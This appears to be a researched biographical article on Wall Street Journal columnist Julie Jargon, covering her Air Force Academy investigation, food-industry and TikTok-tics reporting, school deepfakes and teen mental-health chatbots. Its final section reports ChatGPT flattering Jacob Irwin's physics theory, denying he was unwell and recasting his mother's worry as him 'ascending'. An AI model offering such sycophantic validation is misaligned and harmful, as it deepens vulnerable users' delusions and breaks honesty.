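# Julie Jargon: from food reporter to Family & Tech columnist at The Wall Street Journal

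## Early reporting and the food industry beat, to 2019

Julie Jargon is a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, where she writes Family & Tech, a column on how technology affects family life. Her work bears on AI safety because she has reported several cases of people whose delusions grew in long conversations with chatbots. When she reported those cases, she had been a journalist for more than twenty years, mostly covering local politics, the Air Force, and the companies that make and sell food.

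Jargon grew up in Denver and interned at Westword, the city's alternative weekly, in 1993 while in high school. After the University of Colorado, she covered education and local politics for the Boulder Planet, a small paper that has since closed. She told Newtown Moms, a parenting site, that it was one of her favourite jobs and that she learned the value of local news there. She returned to Westword as a staff writer in 1999 and left in June 2004 for Chicago, where she worked at Crain's Chicago Business. In 2007 she joined the Journal's Chicago office to cover the food industry.

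### "The War Within"

Jargon made her name with a story for Westword. In October 2002 her editor suggested that she look into an e-mail from a cadet at the US Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs. The cadet wrote that a fellow cadet had raped her and that the academy had done little about her complaint. Jargon told Women's eNews, in *Jargon Shatters Secrecy of Air Force Assault*, that the message was "kind of this plea for help". She reasoned that a cadet would not risk writing from an academy account unless she had tried everything else.

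Westword may not have been the only newsroom with the tip. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Upheaval at the Academy* (2004), two women e-mailed similar allegations to several news organisations and to the office of Senator Wayne Allard of Colorado in late 2002. If it was the same message, Jargon's advantage was the three months she then spent working on it.

The result, Westword's *The War Within*, ran on 30 January 2003 at nearly 10,000 words. Jargon built it around three women.

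Lisa Ballas, a senior, said that a cadet raped her at an off-campus party in October 2001 although she repeatedly told him to stop. She reported it the next day. The case went to an Article 32 hearing, which roughly combines a grand jury and a preliminary hearing. Prosecutors did not enter the hospital evidence or call all the witnesses who supported her. The academy's chief of military justice told Jargon that prosecutors often hold material back for the trial. The investigating officer thought the government could not prove the case, and Brigadier General Taco Gilbert, the commandant of cadets, dropped the charges before trial. Ballas said he also told her that her behaviour that night was wrong and that he would have liked to punish her along with the man she had accused.

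Jessica Brakey's case is less clear. She said that an older cadet raped her during field training in August 2000, but she didn't file a report until two years later, after he had graduated. By then an Air Force psychologist had diagnosed her with a personality disorder, police had arrested her after a fight with her boyfriend, and a medical board had recommended her removal. Brakey believed she would still have been a cadet if she had never mentioned the rape. The chronology doesn't show whether she was right, because the board acted three months before her formal report but after she had told the psychologist of a rape, which he recorded. Later summaries, including Westword's own, said the academy had punished or expelled all three women after they reported, but Jargon's original account was more complicated.

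The third woman, a freshman named Justine Parks, had been drinking and had broken other rules on the night she said she was assaulted. Under academy policy, victims would "generally not be disciplined" for such things, but she received seven disciplinary "hits". The cadet volunteer who had encouraged her to report resigned in protest, and Jargon quoted his letter, in which he wrote that Parks would have been better off "if she had never come forward". The letter is probably the strongest document in the piece, because he wrote it as a volunteer in the academy's own victim-support programme, two months before publication.

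Jargon also drew on sworn statements from party guests, the transcript of Brakey's disciplinary hearing, and a letter in which academy staff admitted misplacing Ballas's request for her own evidence for more than five months. She included material that hurt her subjects' cases, such as a guest's statement that Ballas had said she was as much at fault as the man. She changed the name of the cadet whom Brakey accused because nobody had ever charged him. In the Newtown Moms interview, she called the story the most difficult she had covered. Frightened sources kept changing their minds about going public, and she said academy officials tried to intimidate her.

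### What followed, and who had acted first

According to a September 2003 timeline in Westword's *Follow That Story*, Allard wrote to Air Force Secretary James Roche on the day the story was published. Other news organisations ignored the story for about two weeks. "I thought it was pretty big news," Jargon told Women's eNews. Then a local ABC affiliate ran its own reports, the Associated Press followed, and more current and former cadets came forward.

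Gilbert had answered Jargon in writing that nothing justified the alleged assault on Ballas, but that "she did engage in some very high-risk behavior that night", and he compared her to someone walking down a dark alley with hundred-dollar bills hanging out of his pockets. On 20 February Allard publicly objected to those remarks. A month later he and Senator John Warner called for new leadership at the academy and singled out Gilbert. On 25 March Roche announced the removal of Gilbert and two colonels. Two days later the Air Force reassigned the superintendent, Lieutenant General John Dallager, who later retired at a lower rank. Gilbert's removal is easier to trace to Jargon's reporting than anything else that followed the article, because the senators were using an answer he had given her.

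By the Air Force's account, the official inquiry began four weeks before Westword published. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Report Concerning the Deterrence of and Response to Incidents* (2003), by a working group under the service's general counsel, Roche received an e-mail on 2 January 2003 about assaults that the academy's leaders had ignored. The e-mail had first been addressed to female cadets, and he immediately ordered a review. An academy statement from that February, Air Force Falcons' *Zero Tolerance For Sexual Assault*, also dates the order to "several weeks ago". Both accounts come from the Air Force, and Roche did not announce the review publicly until 14 February, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

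Congress also wanted an outside inquiry, and the resulting Panel to Review Sexual Misconduct Allegations (2003), led by former congresswoman Tillie Fowler, credited "recent widespread media attention". The two versions can be reconciled, since the January e-mail probably started the review, while the coverage made it public and made it hard for the Air Force to keep the commanders in place.

Three cases cannot establish a pattern, however well a reporter documents them. Better evidence on that came in May 2003, when Pentagon staff surveyed the academy's female cadets and got 579 usable responses from a population of 659. In the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the United States Air Force Academy Sexual Assault Survey* (2003), the main figures were these:

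| What cadets reported from their time at the academy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sexual assault, including rape | 109 | 18.8% of respondents |
| Rape or attempted rape | 43 | 7.4% of respondents |
| Harassment through sexual teasing, jokes, remarks or questions | 397 | 68.6% of respondents |
| Assaults that they reported to authorities | 33 | 18.6% of 177 incidents |
| Reprisal after reporting | 14 | 42.4% of the 33 |

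The last row is the most relevant to Jargon's argument that the academy punished women for coming forward. It is also the least reliable, because it rests on 14 incidents and the survey's designers never defined "reprisal". The Air Force also objected to the definition of sexual assault, which ranged from rape to unwanted touching through clothing. The inspector general's staff conceded some difficulty with that definition but did not accept that most of the incidents were wrongly classified. The objection does not apply to the rape figure, because the survey's wording for rape was nearly the same as military law's.

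The Air Force's working group found "no systemic acceptance of sexual assault" and no systemic mistreatment of cadets who reported it. The Fowler panel rejected the first finding, citing 142 allegations in ten years, and accused the general counsel of trying to shield Air Force headquarters. Its members also asked Colonel Laurie Slavec, one of the officers Roche had removed, whether she had disciplined women who alleged assault. She replied that no such victim had ever served a punishment. Academy officials later clarified that some had been under investigation for breaking rules, and that commanders had placed some of them on restriction during the investigations. Jargon had reported similar treatment of Parks.

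None of these inquiries proved the individual allegations. According to doc.surf's *2003 United States Air Force Academy sexual assault scandal*, the Associated Press reported in January 2007 that civilian prosecutors had declined to file charges in the case that started the scandal, because they could not meet the burden of proof.

The series won Jargon several prizes, though accounts of them differ slightly. In June 2004 she tied for first place in national reporting at the Livingston Awards, which are for journalists under 35 and carry $10,000, according to *Westword Writer Ties for a First in Livingston Awards* (2004) from AAN, the newsweeklies' trade association. Westword's own notice that month, *Follow That Story*, doesn't mention the tie. Westword and Women's eNews both described her prize from Investigative Reporters and Editors, a national journalism organisation, as first place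 among weeklies, while AAN's *Westword Reporter Takes Second in Public Interest Contest* (2004) called it a certificate. These may be two names for one prize. The same AAN notice reported that she came second for Northwestern University's John Bartlow Martin Award. She also came second for investigative reporting among the larger papers in the newsweeklies' own contest, according to AAN's *Alternative Newsweekly Award Winners Announced*.

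### Food and restaurants

At the Journal, Jargon covered companies and relied mostly on corporate sources. An early example is *Kraft Reinvents Iconic Oreo To Win In China* (1 May 2008). Kraft had sold the American Oreo in China since 1996, and sales had been flat for five years when a marketing executive, Shawn Warren, arrived in 2005. His team learned that Chinese consumers found the cookie too sweet, and a pack of 14 for five yuan too expensive. Kraft tested 20 recipes with less sugar and brought out a smaller pack at two yuan. It also trained 300 students as "brand ambassadors" to spread the American habit of eating cookies with milk, and some of them rode around Beijing on bicycles with Oreo wheel covers. In 2006 it dropped the round shape for a new product, a four-layer wafer coated in chocolate, which became the best-selling biscuit in China that year.

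Jargon used the Oreo to explain a change in how Kraft was run. The chief executive, Irene Rosenfeld, was moving decisions from headquarters in Illinois to managers abroad, and the Oreo was her best example of the change working. She needed a success to show because Kraft had reported a 13% fall in quarterly profit the day before.

The piece is weak because nearly all of its explanation comes from the company. Kraft changed the recipe, price, marketing and product within about two years, and a reader cannot tell which change caused the turnaround. The one Beijing shopper Jargon quoted said that most of his friends still found Oreos too sweet. Spiller (2008), in *Oreo Redux*, a column for a magazine about Chinese food, was less impressed with Kraft. He suggested that proper market research might have shown at the outset that Chinese people were not known for eating sweet cookies. The turnaround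 lasted. A business case by staff at SMU, a Singapore university, put Oreo's sales in China at $20 million in 2005 and $400 million in 2012 (SMU, 2013).

Her August 2009 story about Starbucks drew much more argument. *Latest Starbucks Buzzword* (Jargon, 2009) described how a chain that had built its business as the opposite of fast food was, in a recession, borrowing methods from Toyota. "Lean" production means removing wasted time and motion from work. At more than 11,000 American stores, baristas would no longer bend to scoop coffee from below the counter or stand waiting for old coffee to drain. Scott Heydon, the "vice president of lean thinking", toured the regions with a ten-person team, a stopwatch and a Mr. Potato Head toy. The team challenged managers to assemble and re-box the toy against the clock, a detail that Convenience Store News' *Starbucks Finds Ways to Speed Up* highlighted.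 Starbucks credited the drive with helping its results, but some baristas feared that it would turn them into "coffee-making automatons", in the words of a reprint, *Recession forces Starbucks to think lean* (2009).

Efficiency conflicted with the company's appeal, since it charged high prices partly for the feeling that nobody was hurrying. Sellers (2009), in *Guest Post*, made the same point in Fortune the day the article appeared, writing that efficiency could rob the brand of the "romance" that its chief executive, Howard Schultz, liked to talk about.

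Enthusiasts for lean methods were annoyed. A blogger complained in *A Defense of Lean and of Lean at Starbucks* (2009) that the Journal usually got lean wrong, and objected to the words "buzzword" and "Japanese". Both were in the headline, which an editor writes at most newspapers. John Shook, the former Toyota executive whom Jargon had named as an adviser to Starbucks, published a more substantial reply on the Lean Enterprise Institute's website. He argued that workers in a lean system redesign their own jobs, whereas McDonald's designs the work at headquarters and sends it out to the stores. He wrote that Starbucks aimed to make routine tasks quicker so that baristas had a few more seconds to talk to customers.

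Shook had a stake in the project, and he identified no factual error in the article. He conceded that companies new to lean "inevitably" neglect its social side for a time, and that it was far too early to know whether Starbucks would succeed. According to a later note on the same page, the chain seems to be working again on operational problems "that were being solved back in 2009". Including the baristas' worry in the story was reasonable.

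Jargon moved from Chicago to Southern California around the start of 2014, after ten winters in the Midwest, and kept writing about food companies, increasingly restaurants. In a staff announcement that Roush reprinted in *Jargon becomes WSJ's tech and families columnist* (2019), a Journal editor praised her coverage of Starbucks' troubles, the "dramatic saga" at Papa John's and the "shaky turnaround" at McDonald's, as well as her A-heds, the paper's offbeat features. When Newtown Moms asked about the hardest part of journalism, she recalled how difficult it often was in those years to get information about companies or from them. She left the beat in 2019, when the Journal made her a columnist.

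## The Family & Tech column and the TikTok tics story

The Journal announced Jargon's new job on 6 February 2019. Jason Anders, the paper's chief news editor, called her the "Tech & Families" columnist in the staff note that Roush reprinted. She would belong to the technology bureau but write mainly for the Life & Arts section. Anders wanted her to help readers with "the often perplexing ways technology is changing our most important relationships", and he thought her years of reporting on how companies and their products affect people suited her to the job. The first column appeared on 2 April under the name Family & Tech.

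### Video games and screen time

That column was about children who struggle to stop playing video games. In a Wall Street Journal podcast the next day, *How Videogames Cause Your Kids' Nightly Meltdown* (2019), Jargon also explained the tantrums that follow when a parent switches off a console mid-game.

The column annoyed John Rosemond, a psychologist who writes about parenting. In a hostile summary in *Living with Children*, Rosemond (2019) wrote that Jargon told two "horror stories" about young gamers, then passed on psychologists' advice that parents should worry less about whether a child is addicted and find out whether he is using games to cope with depression, anxiety or stress. He said she also cited a study in which teenagers who played four or more hours a day showed more signs of depression than those who played less, and recommended setting rules and sticking to them.

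Rosemond wrote that the column "could have been written by public relations folks at Sony". He argued that a child who will not stop playing is by definition an addict, and that parents should take the console away. He once persuaded the parents of a 15-year-old to do so. The boy wrecked his room, sulked for two weeks, and then said he felt much better.

One boy's recovery is weak evidence, and Rosemond's definition of addiction is broad enough to include any "non-productive" activity that people find hard to stop. But he had noticed a real gap in the psychologists' advice, which assumed that depression came before heavy play. A link between the two cannot show which came first. He was also right that rules only help parents who can enforce them.

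In an interview with Newtown Moms during the pandemic, Jargon said the biggest misconception about children and screens is "that all screen time is the same and therefore bad". She described her approach as fairly permissive because technology is unavoidable, and she preferred modelling and teaching responsible use to heavy restriction. If a child was watching something unsuitable on YouTube, she would ask whether the child thought it was appropriate and whether there was a better choice. She thought monitoring software had drawbacks, because families give up personal information and children who feel watched find ways around the controls. She suggested starting with the time limits that Apple, Google and Amazon build into their devices.

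She was writing every week by then, and the subjects she listed were mostly about isolation: lonely teenage girls, video games becoming a place for children to meet, and pupils losing motivation in online school. Loneliness and stress were also part of the background to her story about tics.

### What Jargon reported about tics

*Teen Girls Are Developing Tics. Doctors Say TikTok Could Be a Factor* appeared on 16 October 2021 and went viral. Since the start of the pandemic, teenage girls had been arriving at clinics with sudden jerking movements and verbal outbursts. Specialists in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain compared notes and, Jargon wrote, "discovered that most of the girls had something in common: TikTok". The girls had been watching videos by people who said they had Tourette syndrome, a nervous-system disorder that causes repeated involuntary movements and sounds.

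Nobody had counted the cases nationally, as Jargon told her readers. She used figures from four American clinics instead:

| Clinic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati Children's | At most 1 new teenager with tics a month | About 10 a month from March 2020 |
| Texas Children's | 1 or 2 cases a year | About 60 from March 2020 |
| Johns Hopkins | 2–3% of child patients had sudden tic-like behaviours | 10–20% |
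| Rush, Chicago | 10 patients in the previous full year | 20 from March to June 2021 |

The clinics all saw a rise, but nobody could tell from their figures how common the problem was, because a specialist clinic's numbers depend on which patients other doctors refer to it. Rush's earlier figure also seems to cover 2020, which would make it a poor guide to pre-pandemic levels.

Donald Gilbert, a neurologist in Cincinnati, thought the girls' symptoms were real but probably not Tourette's, which is more common in boys and usually develops gradually from a young age. Doctors now call such symptoms functional tic-like behaviours, which are sudden involuntary movements or sounds that resemble Tourette's but differ from it in onset, pattern and cause. Most of the teenagers already had a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. Gilbert told Jargon that psychological stress often produces physical symptoms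 that the patient has seen in somebody else. He had treated patients with non-epileptic seizures, most of whom had seen a relative with epilepsy have a seizure.

On this account, viewers copied tics they saw on TikTok. Outbreaks of this kind used to stay in one place, such as a town in upstate New York where several teenagers developed tics a decade earlier. Two neurologists at Texas Children's argued that social media could now spread them around the world. TikTok's algorithm made repeated exposure likely, since it might show more tic videos to a viewer who lingered on one.

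Caroline Olvera, a doctor at Rush, noticed that many patients were blurting out the word "beans", often in a British accent, including some who didn't speak English. She opened a TikTok account and found a popular British influencer who also blurted out "beans". Olvera studied 3,000 videos and found that 19 of the 28 most-followed Tourette influencers had reported picking up new tics from other people's videos.

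Jargon's main example was a 17-year-old from Texas, whose case was less clear-cut. She had developed tics in November 2020, shortly after learning that she had an inherited connective tissue disorder, and they got worse when she started medicine for it. She had also been struggling with remote school, and had come across tic videos while looking for advice on attention-deficit disorder. She thought the videos might have triggered her tics, but several other things that year might have too.

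### What other outlets made of it

Jargon included doubts about the theory. Joseph McGuire, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins, told her that some children with no access to social media also developed tics, and he pointed to anxiety, depression and stress. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company was consulting experts. But these passages came well after the sentence about what the specialists had "discovered", and that sentence was firmer than the cautious headline.

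Other outlets were less careful. The Daily Beast changed "most of the girls" to "all the teens". KFF Health News dropped the "could" in its headline, *TikTok Blamed For Teen Girls Suddenly Developing Tics*, although the text below it was Jargon's own opening. Fortune (2022) suggested "prolonged use of TikTok" as the cause, but the doctors had been talking about a particular kind of video. Movieguide's headline, *New Report Finds TikTok Can Cause Harmful Motor And Verbal Tics*, went furthest, though it seems to be about a later Journal report. Newser's summary was only two paragraphs long but included McGuire's doubts.

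*The Tourette’s community is livid over the ‘TikTok tics’ media frenzy*, an Input article criticizing the coverage, wrongly described the story in its subheading as being about girls "catching" Tourette syndrome. Jargon had reported that the girls probably had something else.

### Whether the increase was real

Snopes' *Why We Can’t Definitively Say TikTok Causes Tics* pointed out that the clinics had recorded more referrals, which are not the same as diagnoses, and that the claim rested largely on experts' impressions and two short reports in medical journals. Greater awareness of Tourette's online might have sent more girls to the doctor. Techdirt's *Latest Moral Panic* (2021) repeated the point about referrals and added that a journalist can find an academic to support almost any theory.

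Snopes also gave a lower figure for Cincinnati than Gilbert had, reporting 20 referrals in the first half of 2021 in a sentence that also covered a Los Angeles clinic. Gilbert's figure now looks closer to the truth, because *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) lists a 2021 study at the same hospital with 89 such patients.

*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics in children* (Jack, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) provided much better evidence. It used the records of 3.9 million children and teenagers registered with family doctors in England, and counted each patient's first recorded tic. Among girls aged 12 to 18, the rate rose from 2.5 per 10,000 person-years in 2015–2019 to 10.3 in 2020 and 13.1 in 2021. Among boys of the same age, it rose from 4.6 to 4.7 and then 6.2 over the same periods.

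Awareness alone can't easily explain that difference, since boys could see the same videos and visit the same doctors. The girls' rate also peaked in March 2021, seven months before Jargon's story, so the press coverage that followed the story cannot have started the wave. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed emergency-room visits and also found an increase among teenage girls, according to Perez Pintado in *Can TikTok trigger 'tics' in teens?*. The analysis, published in February 2022, supplied some of the national data Jargon had lacked.

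Jack and colleagues could not tell functional tics from Tourette's and had no information about what the girls had watched. But Jargon's doctors were right about the size of the increase.

### Whether the girls had Tourette's after all

Within about a week of the article, the blog Science-Based Medicine published a more expert objection by Jones, a paediatrician who has Tourette's, and Christine Conelea, a psychologist who specialises in it. Conelea had a particular reason to worry about the coverage, because she had helped write one of the early medical editorials, including its paragraph on TikTok. She admitted that she didn't "think too hard about how the public and media might run with" it.

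They argued that doctors may be bad at recognising Tourette's in girls. The textbook patient is a boy whose mild tics begin at about five and fade in his late teens, but that description comes mostly from studies of young, white, affluent boys who had sought treatment. A recent review had found that in females tics peak later, fade less often, and come with more anxiety and depression. Specialists were treating some of these features as signs that the girls did not have Tourette's. Jones and Conelea thought that some of the patients had functional symptoms, some had Tourette's, some had both, and a few might have a form of Tourette's that doctors had overlooked.

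They were right about the mixture. In an international registry of 294 patients with functional tic-like behaviours, which Gary and colleagues summarise, 19% also had Tourette's. The diagnosis can also be circular. Cavanna, Spini and colleagues (2024) warn in *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* that doctors who expect functional tics to be complex will put patients with complex tics in that group and then find that the group has complex tics.

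Still, overlooked Tourette's probably doesn't explain most of the cases. Symptoms in 70% of the registry's patients reached their worst within a month. Of 122 who took standard drugs for tics, between 73% and 89% got no benefit, depending on the drug. Most patients also recover to some extent. Tomczak, Worhach and colleagues (2024), in *Time is ticking for TikTok tics*, followed 56 patients at Boston Children's Hospital for an average of 17 months and rated the tics of 79% as much improved. The review that Conelea cited suggests the opposite would happen if these girls mostly had Tourette's. The Boston doctors knew whose progress they were rating and had no comparison group, but several other clinics have had similar results.

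### How much the videos mattered

"Most of the girls" turned out to be roughly accurate. In the registry, 57% of patients had seen tic-related content before their symptoms began. The figure ranged from 18% in Sydney to 100% in early studies from Calgary, though some clinics counted only patients who had seen such videos. McGuire, the doubter in Jargon's article, co-wrote the 2026 review, which describes the association with social media as strong. His point in 2021 also holds up, because a large minority of the registry's patients reported no such exposure.

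The number of healthy teenagers who had watched the same videos matters more, and few researchers have checked it. A Calgary team compared exposure to tic content among 35 patients, people with Tourette's, and people with neither condition, and found no significant difference. A study that small could easily miss a moderate effect, but Jargon's story needed this comparison, and nobody had made it in 2021. The Tourette's hashtag had billions of views, so a great many teenagers must have watched these videos without developing tics.

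Tics can also spread without TikTok. Public health investigators in Minnesota studied eight girls at one high school who developed them in the autumn of 2021, and concluded that the girls had probably picked them up from each other. All eight had seen tics in person. Gary and colleagues give two figures for how many had seen them online, 38% and 63%. The lower one is probably correct, since Cavanna and colleagues report three girls out of eight. The same thing may have happened around the Texas girl in Jargon's article. A few of her school friends had developed tics, and she didn't know whether they had got them from her or from TikTok.

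The best evidence that the videos played a role is still the resemblance that Olvera noticed. Something similar happened in Germany, where the best-known influencer with tics was a man, Jan Zimmermann. At a clinic in Hannover, nine in ten of the patients whose symptoms followed social media exposure had watched his YouTube channel. Half of these patients were male, whereas girls and women made up 87% of the international registry.

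Copying a word or gesture from a video does not prove that the video made somebody ill. A frightened, isolated teenager might have developed some other functional symptom if she had never seen a tic. *Case Report*, a 2026 paper on functional disorders, describes the process as a kind of learning, in which repeated viewing makes the brain expect a movement and the person then performs it involuntarily, but calls this "still debated". Cavanna and colleagues think that there are probably several causes and that researchers are far from understanding them. Most likely, videos shaped many patients' tics and helped to set off some of them, mainly in girls who were already anxious or under strain, so "could be a factor" was a good choice of words for the headline.

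### The advice, and the people with Tourette's

Jargon ended with advice for parents. Doctors suggested keeping children away from tic videos for several weeks, seeing a specialist if the tics were severe, keeping to a normal routine and not fussing over the symptoms. Gilbert also recommended sport or yoga, while admitting that this was "not evidence-based".

Nobody has properly tested the rest of the advice either. Gary and colleagues found only two studies designed to test a treatment, neither with a control group. In Boston, patients improved at about the same rate whatever therapy they had, and Tomczak and colleagues suspect that the reopening of society explains much of the improvement. Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Follow‐Up of Patients with Mass Social Media‐Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of the Hannover patients about two years later. Those who had cut their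 time on social media had not improved significantly more than those who had increased it. That result counts against blaming TikTok use in general, but it is little help in judging a short break from tic videos, which was the actual advice. Such a break is easy to try and probably harmless.

Some people with Tourette's objected to the coverage itself. Jaleesa Jenkins, a YouTuber with the condition, told Input that doctors had once accused her of faking, and that people were now telling her they were afraid to seek help. Ben Brown, who hosts a podcast about Tourette's, feared that parents would dismiss a daughter's tics as a trend. These are anecdotes, and Input conceded that Jargon had included a sceptic and had made clear how informal the evidence was. But when she reported that many doctors doubted the influencers' diagnoses, she didn't quote any of the influencers or anyone else with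 Tourette's. The doctors had some grounds for doubt, since experts who later assessed popular videos found most of the portrayals inaccurate or atypical. Jargon should still have given the influencers a chance to reply, because their honesty was in question.

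## The turn to AI: fake nudes at a school, teenagers' chatbots and Jacob Irwin

In early November 2023, two years after the tics story, The Wall Street Journal published Jargon's *Fake Nudes of Real Students Cause an Uproar*. Girls at Westfield High School, in an affluent New Jersey town outside New York City, had learned that boys were sharing deepfake nudes of them in group chats. Deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings of real people.

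### Pictures that the families had not seen

One mother said her daughter had told her that sophomore boys were whispering among themselves on Monday 16 October. That Friday a boy explained to some of the girls that at least one student had taken girls' photos from the internet, used an AI website to turn them into pornography, and shared the results with other boys. The girls went to school administrators, who began interviewing boys. The principal, Mary Asfendis, wrote to parents the same day that this was "a very serious incident" and that she believed the images were gone. The school district would not tell Jargon how many students were involved or whether it had disciplined anyone.

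In a local Facebook group, some parents wanted harsh punishment and others thought the town should forgive a youthful mistake. Dorota Mani, whose 14-year-old daughter Francesca was one of the girls, said she was "terrified by how this is going to surface and when". Her family was one of four that went to the police. She met at her home with the mayor, a state senator and other parents, and the Journal listened by phone. Francesca told the group that she had cried at first and then decided to be angry and speak up for the other girls. Some of her classmates had deleted their social media accounts.

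The evidence was thinner than the headline suggests. Neither the parents Jargon interviewed nor their daughters had seen the pictures. A person familiar with the investigation said the police hadn't either, and the district would not say whether its staff had. Several girls knew they were in the pictures only because boys had named them to administrators. Jargon reported all of this, and the school's confirmation leaves little doubt that something of the kind happened. But she could not establish how many girls were affected, how explicit the pictures were or who had made them. None of the boys gave their side.

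The article also left out when the pictures were shared. Asfendis told parents in an email that it happened over the summer, according to Axios' *Teens exploited by fake nudes illustrate threat of unregulated AI*. A school spokeswoman gave the same timing in an Associated Press report published by WHYY, *Teen girls are being victimized by deepfake nudes*. The pictures had therefore been around for weeks at least by mid-October, when Jargon's account starts, but her readers might assume that the school had caught the episode within days.

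### The law then and now

When Jargon wrote, a handful of states had outlawed the distribution of faked pornography or allowed victims to sue over it. New Jersey was not one of them. Jon Bramnick, the state senator at Mani's meeting, told her he would draft a bill if he found no law or pending bill that covered the case. WHYY reported that another senator, Kristin Corrado, had introduced one earlier that year, but that it had stalled for months.

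The legal gap was narrower for schoolgirls than for adults. Natalie Elizaroff, a lawyer in Chicago, told Jargon that laws against child sexual-abuse material could apply because they cover computer-generated images of minors. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told the Associated Press much the same about New Jersey's law, but said it did not protect adults. Proof was the harder problem in Westfield. Elizaroff said prosecutors would have to show that the person depicted was a minor, that the content was explicit, and that somebody had created, possessed or distributed it. Proving that a picture is explicit is hard without a copy of it, and a new law on deepfakes would not have changed that.

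Governor Phil Murphy signed a new New Jersey law on 2 April 2025 with Francesca Mani present, according to his office's *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2025). The statute, New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2025, Chapter 40* (2025), penalises producing and spreading "deceptive audio or visual media", a category much broader than pornography. Offenders face up to five years in prison or fines of up to $30,000, according to Rutgers (2025). The following month, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

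Fortune (2025) traced the New Jersey law partly to the story of Francesca Mani, who had been lobbying legislators with her mother since 2023. Jargon's article helped make the case known outside the town, but there is no evidence that it changed any votes. In WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime*, Mani said she was told that the only punishment for the person responsible was a short suspension.

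### Chatbots that listen to teenagers

Jargon's columns in early 2025 were more hopeful about AI. They covered AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, and focused on two that companies had designed to support young people's mental health.

Jargon (2025), in *A Mental-Health Chatbot Becomes Children's Confidant*, described Troodi, a chatbot on phones that Troomi Wireless, a Utah company, sells to parents who want to restrict what their children do online. According to the fuller text in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, another start-up had built Troodi on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions and auditing from clinicians. Several thousand parents had switched it on since November 2024. They could read their children's saved conversations with it and would get an automatic alert if a child mentioned self-harm.

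Taylee Johnson, a 14-year-old near Nashville, confided in Troodi about moving house and a coming science test. "Sometimes I forget she's not a real person," she told Jargon. Her mother had activated the chatbot without mentioning it because she thought Taylee would be "weirded out" by the suggestion. Other parents were pleased too, although they had all chosen to buy the phone. The one complaint came from a mother in Oregon, who said Troodi had flagged her daughter's remark about pizza because the word can be sexual code among teenagers. Stephen Schueller, a psychologist with no ties to the company, raised the more serious concern that children might confide in the chatbot and then not open up to anyone else.

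Jargon also reminded readers of Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave dieting advice. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reported that university researchers had built Tessa to give fixed answers from a decision tree. A clinical trial found that version effective, but Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI, which can compose new answers. The association said it had not known about the change, while Cass said it had kept to its contract. The trial therefore provided little evidence about the version that gave the bad advice. Troodi used generative AI from the start, and Jargon cited no trial of it. Its manufacturer nevertheless advertised her column, in Troomi's *Troodi*, as evidence of a "transformative impact on families".

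Six weeks later, *School Counselors Not Available?* (Jargon, 2025) described Sonny, a more cautiously designed texting service. A start-up called Sonar sold it to school districts for $20,000 to $30,000 a year. AI suggested replies, but staff with backgrounds in fields such as psychology and social work could edit them or write their own. If a student spoke of suicide or violence, Sonar told parents and the school, and the police if necessary. Michelle Herrera Rojas, a 17-year-old in California, said that a text asking about her college applications had made her feel that someone cared. She also liked that, unlike with her friends, she didn't have to worry about annoying Sonny.

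The article first said that Sonny was available to 4,500 schools, which Jargon corrected the same day to 4,500 students. The strongest claim for the service came from Ashley Sharp, who had helped bring it to a high school in Arkansas and said that behaviour infractions had since fallen by 26%. Only 175 of the school's 565 students had signed up, and Jargon gave no figures for similar schools without Sonny, so the service may not have caused the fall.

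Her emphasis on the human staff now looks well judged. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), researchers from the children's media watchdog and Stanford posed as teenagers in crisis. With Sonar and a similar school service, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The researchers rated Sonar's overall risk "minimal" and gave an "unacceptable" rating to Wysa, a popular app that teenagers can download themselves. The AI in the school services missed warning signs too, but staff were there to catch them. The researchers warned that staff might in time approve the AI's suggestions without much thought. They found little evidence that any of these apps help teenagers for long. In the largest study of young users, which tested the other school service, the reduction in distress was gone by three months.

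Most teenagers who confide in AI don't have that kind of supervision. Jargon wrote in the Troodi column that children were already telling ChatGPT about their feelings, often without their parents' knowledge. The share of young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice has since risen from about one in eight to one in five in a single year, according to a commentary by researchers in STAT, *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026). OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Common Sense Media found that most of its safeguards failed, including alerts to parents about self-harm, according to Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

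### Jacob Irwin's theory

In July 2025 Jargon reported on an adult whom nobody was supervising. Her Wall Street Journal article *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) was the first of three she wrote about people whose delusions grew as they talked with chatbots. The other two, about Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas, involved deaths.

Jacob Irwin was a 30-year-old IT worker in Wisconsin, on the autism spectrum, with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years, mostly for technical problems. In March 2025, a few months after a painful breakup, he began discussing his idea for a faster-than-light spaceship with it. He asked the chatbot to find flaws in the theory, but by May it was telling him the theory was correct. When Irwin objected that it sounded like "a hype man", it replied that he "rewrote physics" and that this was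 history, not hype.

Irwin planned to publish a paper on his birthday, 24 May. He told ChatGPT he hoped he wasn't crazy, and it replied, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" At his birthday party, his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, told him that something might be wrong, and he told the chatbot about that too. "She thought you were spiraling," it answered. "You were ascending." By then he was barely sleeping or eating, and he asked whether he was unwell. ChatGPT's reply began "No. Not by any clinical standard", and said he was in "a state of extreme awareness".

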